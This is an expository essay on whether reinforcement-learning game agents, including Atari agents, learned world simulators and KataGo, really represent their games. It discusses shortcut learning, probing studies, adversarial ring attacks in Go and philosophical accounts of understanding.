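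Researchers often measure how much a small change to each pixel would alter a network's output, and highlight the pixels with the most effect. This shows which objects influence the output but not what the network uses them for, and it had made the Pong agents look sounder than they were. For PPO on Pong, the ball and both paddles are highlighted, which suggests that the agent follows everything that matters. But in the example above, the ball's pixels affect the aim even when w is only 0.2. The agent might also use the ball for something other than aiming, such as predicting when it will arrive.

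Researchers could get stronger evidence for this shortcut by stopping the opponent's paddle at various heights and checking whether the agent's paddle goes to the same height. The reported scores show that the stationary paddle ruins the agents' play, and the shortcut is the most natural explanation. In earlier experiments that Blüml and colleagues cite, agents also played worse when the opponent was hidden from them, which supports the same explanation.

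### Did people and agents face the same test?

The volunteers had advantages over the agents. They already knew what balls, cars and ladders are, and they could read the rules. For Freeway, the information page told them that all the cars had stopped. They always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Some of the volunteers' improvement must come from practice. Measuring how quickly an agent learns a new game would be a fairer comparison in this respect.

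These advantages weaken the claim in the paper's title more than its evidence for shortcuts. The human scores are mainly a check that the altered games were not harder, and people's prior knowledge of balls can't explain why an agent with 39 days of play at Pong needs the opponent's paddle to find the ball. But that check is weak for Pong. The volunteers lost heavily both times, by about 15 points and then by about 12, and with so few players the difference could be chance.

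Comparing changes in performance also leaves out how well each player scored, so the volunteers' greater consistency across versions doesn't mean they were better players. By the formula above, the volunteers improved by 55% at Pong and PPO got 85% worse, but in the altered game the volunteers beat random play by 8.4 points and PPO beat it by 5.6. In Breakout with a red ball and paddle, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still scored more than seven times the volunteers' average.

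In some games, the change removed the task the agent had learned. In Kangaroo, the goal is for a mother kangaroo to climb up to her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that trained agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. Without monkeys, such an agent might track its position perfectly and still score 0, because it never learned to climb to the joey.

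The results were similar in Seaquest without enemies, and they confirm the suspicion about divers that the 2016 map raised. C51, PPO and IMPALA scored 0, and the best of the other agents reached 1,392, while the volunteers collected divers and scored more than 12,000. The failures in these two games have more to do with the agents' goals than with their understanding of the situation. But they also show that the agents couldn't find another way to earn points when the usual one disappeared. An agent that planned from the consequences of its actions might have found one.

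### Unfamiliar screens

The Breakout results suggest that some of the failures occurred because the altered screen, which was outside the agent's training data, disrupted its perception. PPO's score hardly changed when all the bricks turned red (391 before, 413 after), but it fell to 4 when the ball and paddle turned red. PPO receives the screen in greyscale, so the new colour appears as a different brightness. The network probably could no longer detect the ball, though it may still have been able to respond correctly to a ball it could detect.

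Blüml and colleagues address this with agents that receive the objects on the screen instead of the full image, for example as a list of positions and sizes. As expected, colour changes barely affected these agents. The most robust type, which chooses actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents still did much worse on most changes to gameplay, so trouble recognising objects explains only part of the failures.

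Input given as a list of object positions can also be unfamiliar. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is rarely far from the ball for long, so the altered game produces combinations of positions that even an object-based agent has rarely seen. Any test of which of two cues an agent uses has this problem, because it must include cases where the cues disagree. Unfamiliarity alone also doesn't explain why one unfamiliar feature does harm while another doesn't. An agent that took the ball's height only from the ball would be unaffected by an oddly placed paddle.

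The scores also can't show what the networks represent beyond what the agents rely on when they act. A Pong agent might represent the ball's true height in an early layer and then give it too little weight, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles. Blüml and colleagues did not probe the networks, so the paper's conclusion that agents fail to learn coherent representations goes beyond this evidence.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, extended these tests to games they had rewritten from scratch. Several of them had also worked on HackAtari, so this is not an independent check. They trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested it on a wider range of changes, where performance mostly fell and rarely improved. Agents also learned the same shortcuts in the new versions of games such as Kangaroo, so the shortcuts probably don't depend on quirks of the original programs.

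Rewriting the games allows changes that memory edits can't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo or turning a bonus into a penalty. The second change is a poor test of what an agent knows, since a person couldn't guess it either without a hint or a chance to try the game. But the rewritten games run so fast that an agent can complete 100 million steps of training from images in under an hour. Researchers could therefore let agents practise on an altered game, as the volunteers did, and see how quickly they recover.

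### Networks trained to predict the game

The HackAtari agents learned from reward, and an agent can earn reward in Pong without looking at the ball. A network that has to predict the next frame, however, must work out where to draw the ball. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Both are learned simulators in which a separate agent can practise. IRIS compresses each frame into a four-by-four grid of symbols and predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

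Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames of each game to read positions and the score from the networks' activations. The table shows R² for Breakout at each network's best layer. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

| Fact | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
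| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe on the pixels already finds the paddle and the score, so only the ball's position is evidence that the networks make anything easier to read. The pixel baseline for the ball is doubtful, because a result far below 0 means that the probe fitted accidental patterns in its training frames. This happens easily when there are thousands of pixels and not many more frames than pixels. In IRIS, most of the improvement also comes from the part that compresses single frames, which already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The part that predicts the next frame raised this only to 0.85.

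In Pong, the probes located the ball much better, with an R² of about 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to the simpler picture. For the ball's height, the probe may instead have learned the same shortcut as the agents. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a probe could score well by reading the paddle's height. Testing the probes on the altered Pong would separate the two explanations, but the study used only the original game.

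To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted its activations in Breakout along the direction a probe had found and measured how much the predicted symbols changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the representations are "functionally used". This evidence is much weaker than that from Othello-GPT or Sokoban, because Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions or whether the predicted ball moved to the intended position. At the largest shift shown, editing the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as editing the ball's.

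The probes still show that a network trained to predict can represent the ball's position in a form that is easy to decode, at least in Breakout, where there is no opponent's paddle to infer it from. So when a reward-trained agent relies on a shortcut, the cause may be its training objective rather than a general inability of neural networks to represent the game. One could test this by having IRIS predict what follows frames from the altered Pong. If it represents the ball separately from the opponent's paddle, the ball in its predicted frames should stay on course while the paddle stands still. Researchers could then train an agent inside the simulator and see whether its performance also collapses when the real opponent stops moving.

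## Go: a superhuman player that misjudges a simple position

The Atari agents failed when researchers altered their games, but KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, fails under the rules it trained on. It often lets its opponent capture a large ring of its stones that a beginner could have saved. The evidence supports the conclusion that KataGo's way of judging whether groups of stones are safe works for almost every shape but doesn't extend reliably to rings. This conclusion is narrower than that of some critics, who say KataGo never learned what makes a group safe.

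### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

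A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first. Usually this is because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in one eye would have no liberties while the other is open. A group is *dead* if its owner can't save it. Players usually leave dead groups on the board instead of using moves to capture them. These definitions don't depend on the group's shape, so they apply to both rings and lines.

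### An opponent trained to beat one player

Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a policy and a value function with Monte Carlo tree search. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is probably superhuman with only 128 visits per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary started with random weights and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When searching for a move, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

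The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but it did so by a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary's dead stones still counted under the computer rules. The researchers therefore barred KataGo from passing too soon and repeated the training. The new adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, discovered the ring. It used 600 visits per move in these games:

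| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing restriction only in the first two rows. When KataGo played without it at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

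The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because its search used KataGo's network to predict people's replies, though Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

### How the ring forms

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo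 typically gives itself a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he said the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

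Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, at 100,000 visits per move. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Other programs therefore share the weakness, and it is general enough for a person to exploit in new games without memorising a sequence of moves.

### What is known about the cause

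Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one and has a gap in the other. They chose pairs in which the best moves and the fate of every group were the same, and the score differed by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, rather than the difficulty of the fight around it.

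Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations and found that two or three channels in layer 26 of about 40 changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. But the two networks start to differ before layer 26, so the error may arise earlier. A channel that changes across the whole board may also only reflect the network's estimate of who is winning. The researchers did not edit these channels to see whether KataGo's judgment would improve.

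The best-known explanation is a conjecture by David Wu, KataGo's creator, in the discussion of the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*: in each layer, most information passes only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along it in both directions and adding each stone's liberties on the way. In a line of 20 stones with 5 liberties, the totals stop growing at the ends, and the correct number can be computed at every stone. In a ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties, the totals keep going round. After 20 steps, the total arriving at a stone from each side has reached 5, so adding the two gives at least 10, which makes the group seem much safer than it is.

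Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right, but he had no direct confirmation. The paired positions show that rings matter, but that is also consistent with other explanations. He also estimated that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A faulty counting rule would therefore rarely hurt KataGo's results in self-play, so training would do little to correct it.

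### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, had started from ring positions. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and with enough search it reached the level of top human players.

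New adversaries beat all three:

| Defended player | Visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

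The rows come from different adversaries and different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

The gift attack exploits a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

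The vision transformer's failure counts against part of Wu's conjecture because it shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, though a transformer might learn a similar faulty count. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause, since an agent that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits may never have to correct how it judges groups. They reached this view by elimination, and they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem. They also cite a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which are generally stronger with the same amount of computation, but greater strength in ordinary games wouldn't show that the weakness is gone.

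### Does KataGo have the concept of a living group?

Sceptics argue that KataGo must have learned something that only resembles the concept of a liberty, because it misjudges rings. Someone who has the concept can count a ring's liberties, since the concept doesn't depend on shape. Wu conjectures that KataGo adds up totals from stone to stone instead of counting the distinct empty points next to a group. The two methods agree unless the stones form a loop. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus takes the exploit as support for his old doubt about whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, deeply understood the game or partly relied on massive data.

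This argument applies a stricter standard to KataGo than we apply to people. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them, and we don't conclude that this person lacks the concept of length. Experts make systematic errors in their own field too. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet reported that chess experts who had found a familiar solution kept looking at the squares involved in it, even while they said they were searching for a better one. Nobody can train an adversary on a person the way Wang and colleagues did on KataGo, since a person would remember earlier games and adapt, so we don't know how many such errors a similar search would find in a human champion. The online post's author doubts that it would find any that a weak player could exploit.

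KataGo makes the error because rings are rare, but this doesn't fully answer the sceptic. A concept is useful partly because it covers unfamiliar cases. Still, KataGo correctly judges many other difficult groups, including surrounded ones, so its error with rings doesn't show that it only memorised positions.

Search also corrects some of the errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game it went on to lose. With the original 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. The complete program can therefore sometimes work out from the rules what its network misjudges. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The later adversaries had learned to set traps that become inescapable earlier, about eight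 moves before the capture on average instead of six.

The failed repairs are stronger evidence for the sceptic than the original error. A person who learns why one ring is in danger can apply the lesson to other rings. After nine rounds of training against rings, KataGo still lost to rings with a different arrangement of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say such differences barely affect how hard the ring is for a person to defend. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule.

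Tseng and colleagues go further and say that such programs fail to represent ring shapes. The games don't establish this. KataGo's network might count a ring's liberties correctly in one layer and lose the result in a later one, just as Leela's chess network lost the solutions to some puzzles. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe for the number of liberties and test it on rings.

### What probes on ordinary games would miss

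Most of the probes and maps in the other games used situations from ordinary play, so an error like KataGo's would hardly affect their results. Suppose a probe predicts from KataGo's activations whether a group is safe, and is right in 99% of 100,000 positions. If 100 of those positions contain a dangerous ring and the probe gets them all wrong, correcting those errors would raise its accuracy only to 99.1%. On a t-SNE map, the same positions would be 100 dots among 100,000, probably inside the cluster of safe groups. High accuracy or tidy clusters therefore show that a representation fits the usual cases, but not that it follows the general rule.

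Researchers can build test positions for this purpose. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) built them for *ladders*, chases in which a group flees diagonally across the board while the opponent threatens to capture it at every step. The researchers trained a probe on each network to predict whether the group would escape, and tested it on 166,500 ladders. Networks with transformer layers recognised ladders much better than purely convolutional ones. But this method only finds gaps that someone has already thought of, and nobody had thought of the ring until an adversary found it.

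*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) automates the search for such gaps in models that continue a list of chess moves. In one attack, the opponent always picks the legal move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. A Go network receives the board as input, so a similar opponent would have to target something the network computes, such as the number of liberties. If the probe stayed accurate against this opponent while KataGo kept losing its rings, the network would contain the right count without using it properly.

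## Arguments over what would count as understanding

Some people would deny that KataGo understands Go even if researchers found a correct count of a ring's liberties inside it. The dispute would be about what understanding requires, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed very different answers. Probes and edits are decisive evidence under some of these answers and almost irrelevant under others.

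### Correct behaviour without understanding

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it gives as an answer, and passes them back. To the people outside, he seems to be a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

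Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and would still understand nothing. The critics respond that there would then be two systems in one head, and that the man can't report what the second one knows.

Searle's argument depends on a gap between handling a symbol and knowing what it stands for, and this gap is narrower in a board game. The Chinese word for rice stands for something outside the room, whereas a Go stone is defined by the rules of Go. A program that handled stones correctly in every position would arguably have missed nothing about them. Searle could reply that the rules themselves mean something only to people, but then no probe, edit or altered game could change his verdict. He would have to judge KataGo and a program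 without its weakness the same way, so his argument can't help us tell one agent from another.

Ned Block also denies that correct behaviour is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. It answers each remark by finding a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and reading out the next line. Block says this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, however well it talks. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Unlike Searle, he allows that a program with the right kind of processing might be intelligent, so experiments on a network's internal processing are relevant to his view.

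A trained game agent can't be a table of this kind. For a single layout of walls and targets on an open 8 by 8 Sokoban board, there are 635,376 ways to place four boxes, and about 38 million states once we include the player's position. One network that researchers studied has only 1.29 million weights, and it solves layouts it wasn't trained on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly objected that nobody could build Block's machine because there are far too many possible conversations. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. Ruling out a table also leaves many other kinds of processing, some of which may be hardly better than a table.

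### A working model inside the agent

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carrying a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives before it acts. On this view, an agent understands its situation if it has an internal structure that corresponds to the world and guides what it does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer to avoid the word "understand", but their conditions for a learned, emergent and causal world model make much of this view testable. Craik's model also includes the effects of actions, which their definition does not require.

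Correspondence is easy to find, which is a difficulty for this view. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock runs every program with a finite number of states if we may match physical states to program states however we like. Defenders therefore have to restrict the matching, which is why probes need to be simple and why the agent should act on an edited fact as if it were true.

*General agents contain world models* raises two doubts about these restrictions. Researchers train a probe on labels they have chosen, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. The paper also warns that editing tests risk circular reasoning, because they require the agent to adapt sensibly to the edited fact, and assuming this is much the same as assuming a causal world model from the start.

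The first doubt is a good reason to use simple probes and baselines. The second seems too strong as an objection to the experiments, because their results don't depend on such an assumption. When researchers edited an agent's planned route for a box in Sokoban, they counted how often the box took the new route, and sometimes it didn't. The second doubt is more useful when an edit fails. An agent may have an accurate model and use it badly, so a failed edit doesn't show that the model is missing.

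The evidence that matters most to this position is a probe that beats its baseline, an edit with a specific effect, or an account of how the weights compute the effect of an action, while a high score adds little. The position is vague about accuracy, however. A street map with one wrong street is still a map, but Craik's idea sets no limit on how many streets can be wrong before it stops being one.

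### Causal knowledge that carries over to new tasks

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue that machines need causal models that support explanation and understanding, not just the ability to recognise patterns. They also want machines to build on intuitive theories of physics and psychology when they learn, and to recombine what they know to learn new tasks quickly.

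One of their examples is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A person who has learned the game can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to touch every floe exactly once. An agent trained only to score points has no input for receiving such a goal. By this standard, researchers should test agents with new goals and altered rules, and a successful probe on ordinary games is at best preliminary evidence of understanding.

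The main argument for this standard is that an agent with causal knowledge can tell when a method will stop working. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is usually level with the ball because it follows the ball. A player who knows this will ignore the paddle when it stops following the ball, but a player who knows only that the heights usually match has no reason to ignore it.

But the standard combines how well an agent grasps a subject with how widely it can apply what it has learned, and people often understand a subject well without being able to apply what they learned elsewhere. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess training in 2017 and found little sign that it improves abilities outside chess, yet nobody concludes from this that chess masters don't understand chess.

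Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, encounters this distinction when she judges AlphaGo by the standards of comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. She considers two aspects of creative problem solving and finds that AlphaGo can build mental scenarios, because its tree search tries out sequences of moves, but lacks an understanding that extends beyond one domain.

Animal experiments show why psychologists care about transfer. Alex Taylor and colleagues reported in 2009 on New Caledonian crows that had to pull food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Three of six crows learned to do this. Those three still avoided the trap after the researchers removed incidental features that had marked the safe side, and they then solved a version on a table that looked quite different from the tube. They failed another variation, but their success on the table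 suggests that they had learned something about traps and not just about the look of the tube.

This experiment uses transfer to test whether an animal has learned the cause or a cue. Researchers could run a similar test on AlphaGo within Go, for example by changing the shape of the board. AlphaGo's failure to apply its knowledge outside Go shows that its insight is narrow, as Halina says, but doesn't show what kind of knowledge it has of Go. Its scenario building is a separate issue, because programmers wrote the search and supplied the rules. That doesn't matter if we're asking what the program can do, but it means the search isn't evidence of what training taught the network.

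### Predicting the agent as if it knew

Finding an internal model matters less on Dennett's view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation. For example, we can usually best predict a strong chess program by assuming that it wants to win and sees what the position requires, then looking for the best move.

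Dennett recalls a programmer saying that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, but nothing in the program stated such a rule. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together. If such a tendency counts as a belief, a network could have a belief without storing it in any one place, and a search for that place could fail.

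John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further in 1979. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes him as writing that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", though he cautioned that a machine's beliefs belong to a simpler setting than a person's. But a short rule, that the thermostat turns on the heating below 20 degrees, predicts its behavior just as well as treating it as a knower does. The test is more useful, and harder to pass, if it compares how much the two descriptions predict.

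Different descriptions of an agent often lead to the same predictions in ordinary play. In ordinary Pong, an agent that knows where the ball is makes much the same moves as one that copies the opponent's paddle. If the opponent's paddle stops, we would expect only the copying agent to miss. Dennett's position therefore gives most weight to altered games and unusual positions, much like that of Lake and colleagues, but it doesn't require the agent to succeed in a new domain.

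KataGo's blunder with rings is a problem for this test because if we treat the program as an expert, we predict that it will save its ring, and it doesn't. We could say instead that KataGo falsely believes the ring is safe, which also fits its high estimate of its chances of winning. But we could explain any failure by adding a false belief. Each such exception makes the description longer, and with enough of them it would predict no better than an account of the program's mechanism. By Dennett's standard, understanding is therefore a matter of degree, which he accepts.

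### What general competence implies

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* connects tests of behaviour to tests of internal structure, because it derives a model of the environment from an agent's competence alone.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. Actions may have random effects, but the probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions to suit it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

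The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.1, and goals up to depth 201, the bound is √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, so the estimate lies between roughly 45% and 55%. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the bound is 0.0105, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent can be this competent without having learned that the outcome ever occurs.

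One can recover a probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time, and the goal involves ten pulls. If the agent starts with action a, the gate must open at most k times, and if it starts with action b, more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the gate opens, so it does best to choose the likelier side. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so with k = 2 a good agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so with k = 3 it switches to the other bet. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30%. An agent that does only half as well as possible might switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which makes the estimate less precise. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for pulling the lever and one for the result, and the first action adds one more, so this goal has a depth of 21.

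*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that simpler bets are enough, such as one opening of the gate against several failures in a row. In the example, one opening (30%) is less likely than three failures in a row (34.3%) but more likely than four (24.0%). If an agent always takes the more likely bet, these two choices show that the probability of the gate opening is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

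The same paper points out that these goals require little skill apart from choosing the right bet. Because they have no time limit, an agent that has chosen correctly can wander at random until it happens to pull the lever again and still do as well as possible. The paper warns that adding a time penalty could make its result false. In its treatment of partly hidden worlds, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

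Agents whose goals all concern the very next state are a proven exception. *General agents contain world models* proves that no procedure can recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose two levers open the gate with different probabilities. The best agent pulls the better lever, so its choice shows which lever is better but not how often either works. If the levers are equally good, any choice is optimal, whether they open the gate 1% or 99% of the time. A world model becomes necessary only when goals extend over several steps.

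The paper also reports an experiment on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. But the agents were model-based, meaning they planned with a model they had learned from the data, so the experiment confirms that an agent's choices can reveal its model but provides no evidence that model-free agents develop one.

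The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model, as the paper acknowledges. It applies to any way of producing the right choices, including a gigantic table that lists the best action for every goal and history. The theorem implies that this table would contain a world model, because someone could work out the probabilities from its entries. Block would say that the table understands nothing. The theorem therefore can't settle his dispute with people who judge understanding by behaviour, but it does show that sufficiently general competence requires information about what actions do.

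### Agents with a single objective

Most game agents learn to act for rewards that come much later, so the proven exception for short-sighted agents doesn't apply to them. The theorem doesn't apply either, because they have one fixed objective, like the Crafter agent. Nobody can ask OpenAI Five to bet on how often a spell will hit, and its behavior in each situation reveals only which action it prefers for its own objective.

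An agent's behavior under a single objective may not show how it represents most of its environment. Rooms A and C from the bisimulation example differ only in what the right door does. A well-trained agent opens the left door in both, so its choices don't show whether it represents the difference.

Sokoban is an intermediate case. The targets are in different places in every level, so the agent in effect receives a new goal each time. This may have encouraged it to learn what a push does, which its weights encode. But the theorem doesn't prove that it had to learn this, because the theorem assumes an agent can get from any state to any other, and in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there.

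Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe precisely what an agent with one way of behaving may leave out. They distinguish three things an internal state could model. A model of the environment predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts its actions after any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that occur when this agent acts in this environment.

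The difference can be enormous. In their example, an agent can either toss a hidden coin again or leave it as it is, and after either action it gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. Suppose readings are right 80% of the time. After one reading of heads, the probability of heads is 80%. After two it is 94%, after three it is 98.5%, and it keeps changing as long as the agent leaves the coin alone. A full model of the environment therefore needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, long runs of readings of the same toss never occur, and a joint model needs only five states.

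Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own play may describe only the process that the agent and environment produce together. For example, a probe that decodes OpenAI Five's next tower from its memory predicts what happens when OpenAI Five plays as usual. To find out whether the agent also represents what would happen if it played differently, researchers have to probe for the outcomes of actions it wouldn't usually take. Training includes some of these actions because agents choose partly at random, so an agent trained on a single objective may still learn a broader model, but this isn't guaranteed.

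Even an agent that met all the theorem's conditions could fall short of what Lake and colleagues ask for. *General agents contain world models* notes that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose two lamps always change together because the first one controls the second. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of lamp states is after each action. But these probabilities don't reveal which lamp controls the other, so the agent can't tell what will happen if someone cuts the wire between them.

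### Learning an unfamiliar game

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, propose measuring how quickly a system works out a game it has never seen. They object that existing tests mostly examine fixed representations after enormous amounts of training. They want to test directly for people's ability to keep building and revising their models of the world, often after very little experience.

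They describe learning as inference on several levels. The lowest level is a model of one game, such as what a mushroom does in Super Mario. Higher levels contain more general ideas, such as how platform games tend to work, which make some models of a new game more plausible than others before play begins. A player with good general ideas needs few observations to settle on the right model. If every experiment rules out half of the remaining sets of rules, a player who starts with 16 equally plausible sets needs four experiments, while one who starts with a million needs about 20.

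Players would have to discover the games' rules by experiment. The games should be easy for ordinary people to learn, and varied enough to require different kinds of model, including models of other players. Since a game stops being new once systems have trained on it, Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps generating new ones. They would measure how many attempts a system needs to reach average human performance. They would also examine how it explores, because people tend to try things that reveal the rules, while a standard deep reinforcement learning agent in one study they cite explored much less purposefully.

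The AutumnBench test separates knowledge from the pursuit of reward especially well. A system first explores a small grid world without any reward or goal. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when something breaks the rules, and plan. In one world, adding a grey block lowers a balloon, and the system should recognise a picture in which this does not happen. Since there is no reward to learn, an agent could do well only by learning what actions do.

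Another of their examples is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, where the player must discover even the objective. In one game, the player can slide tiles sideways and must find out that the aim is to line up the cells that match a separate cell at the bottom.

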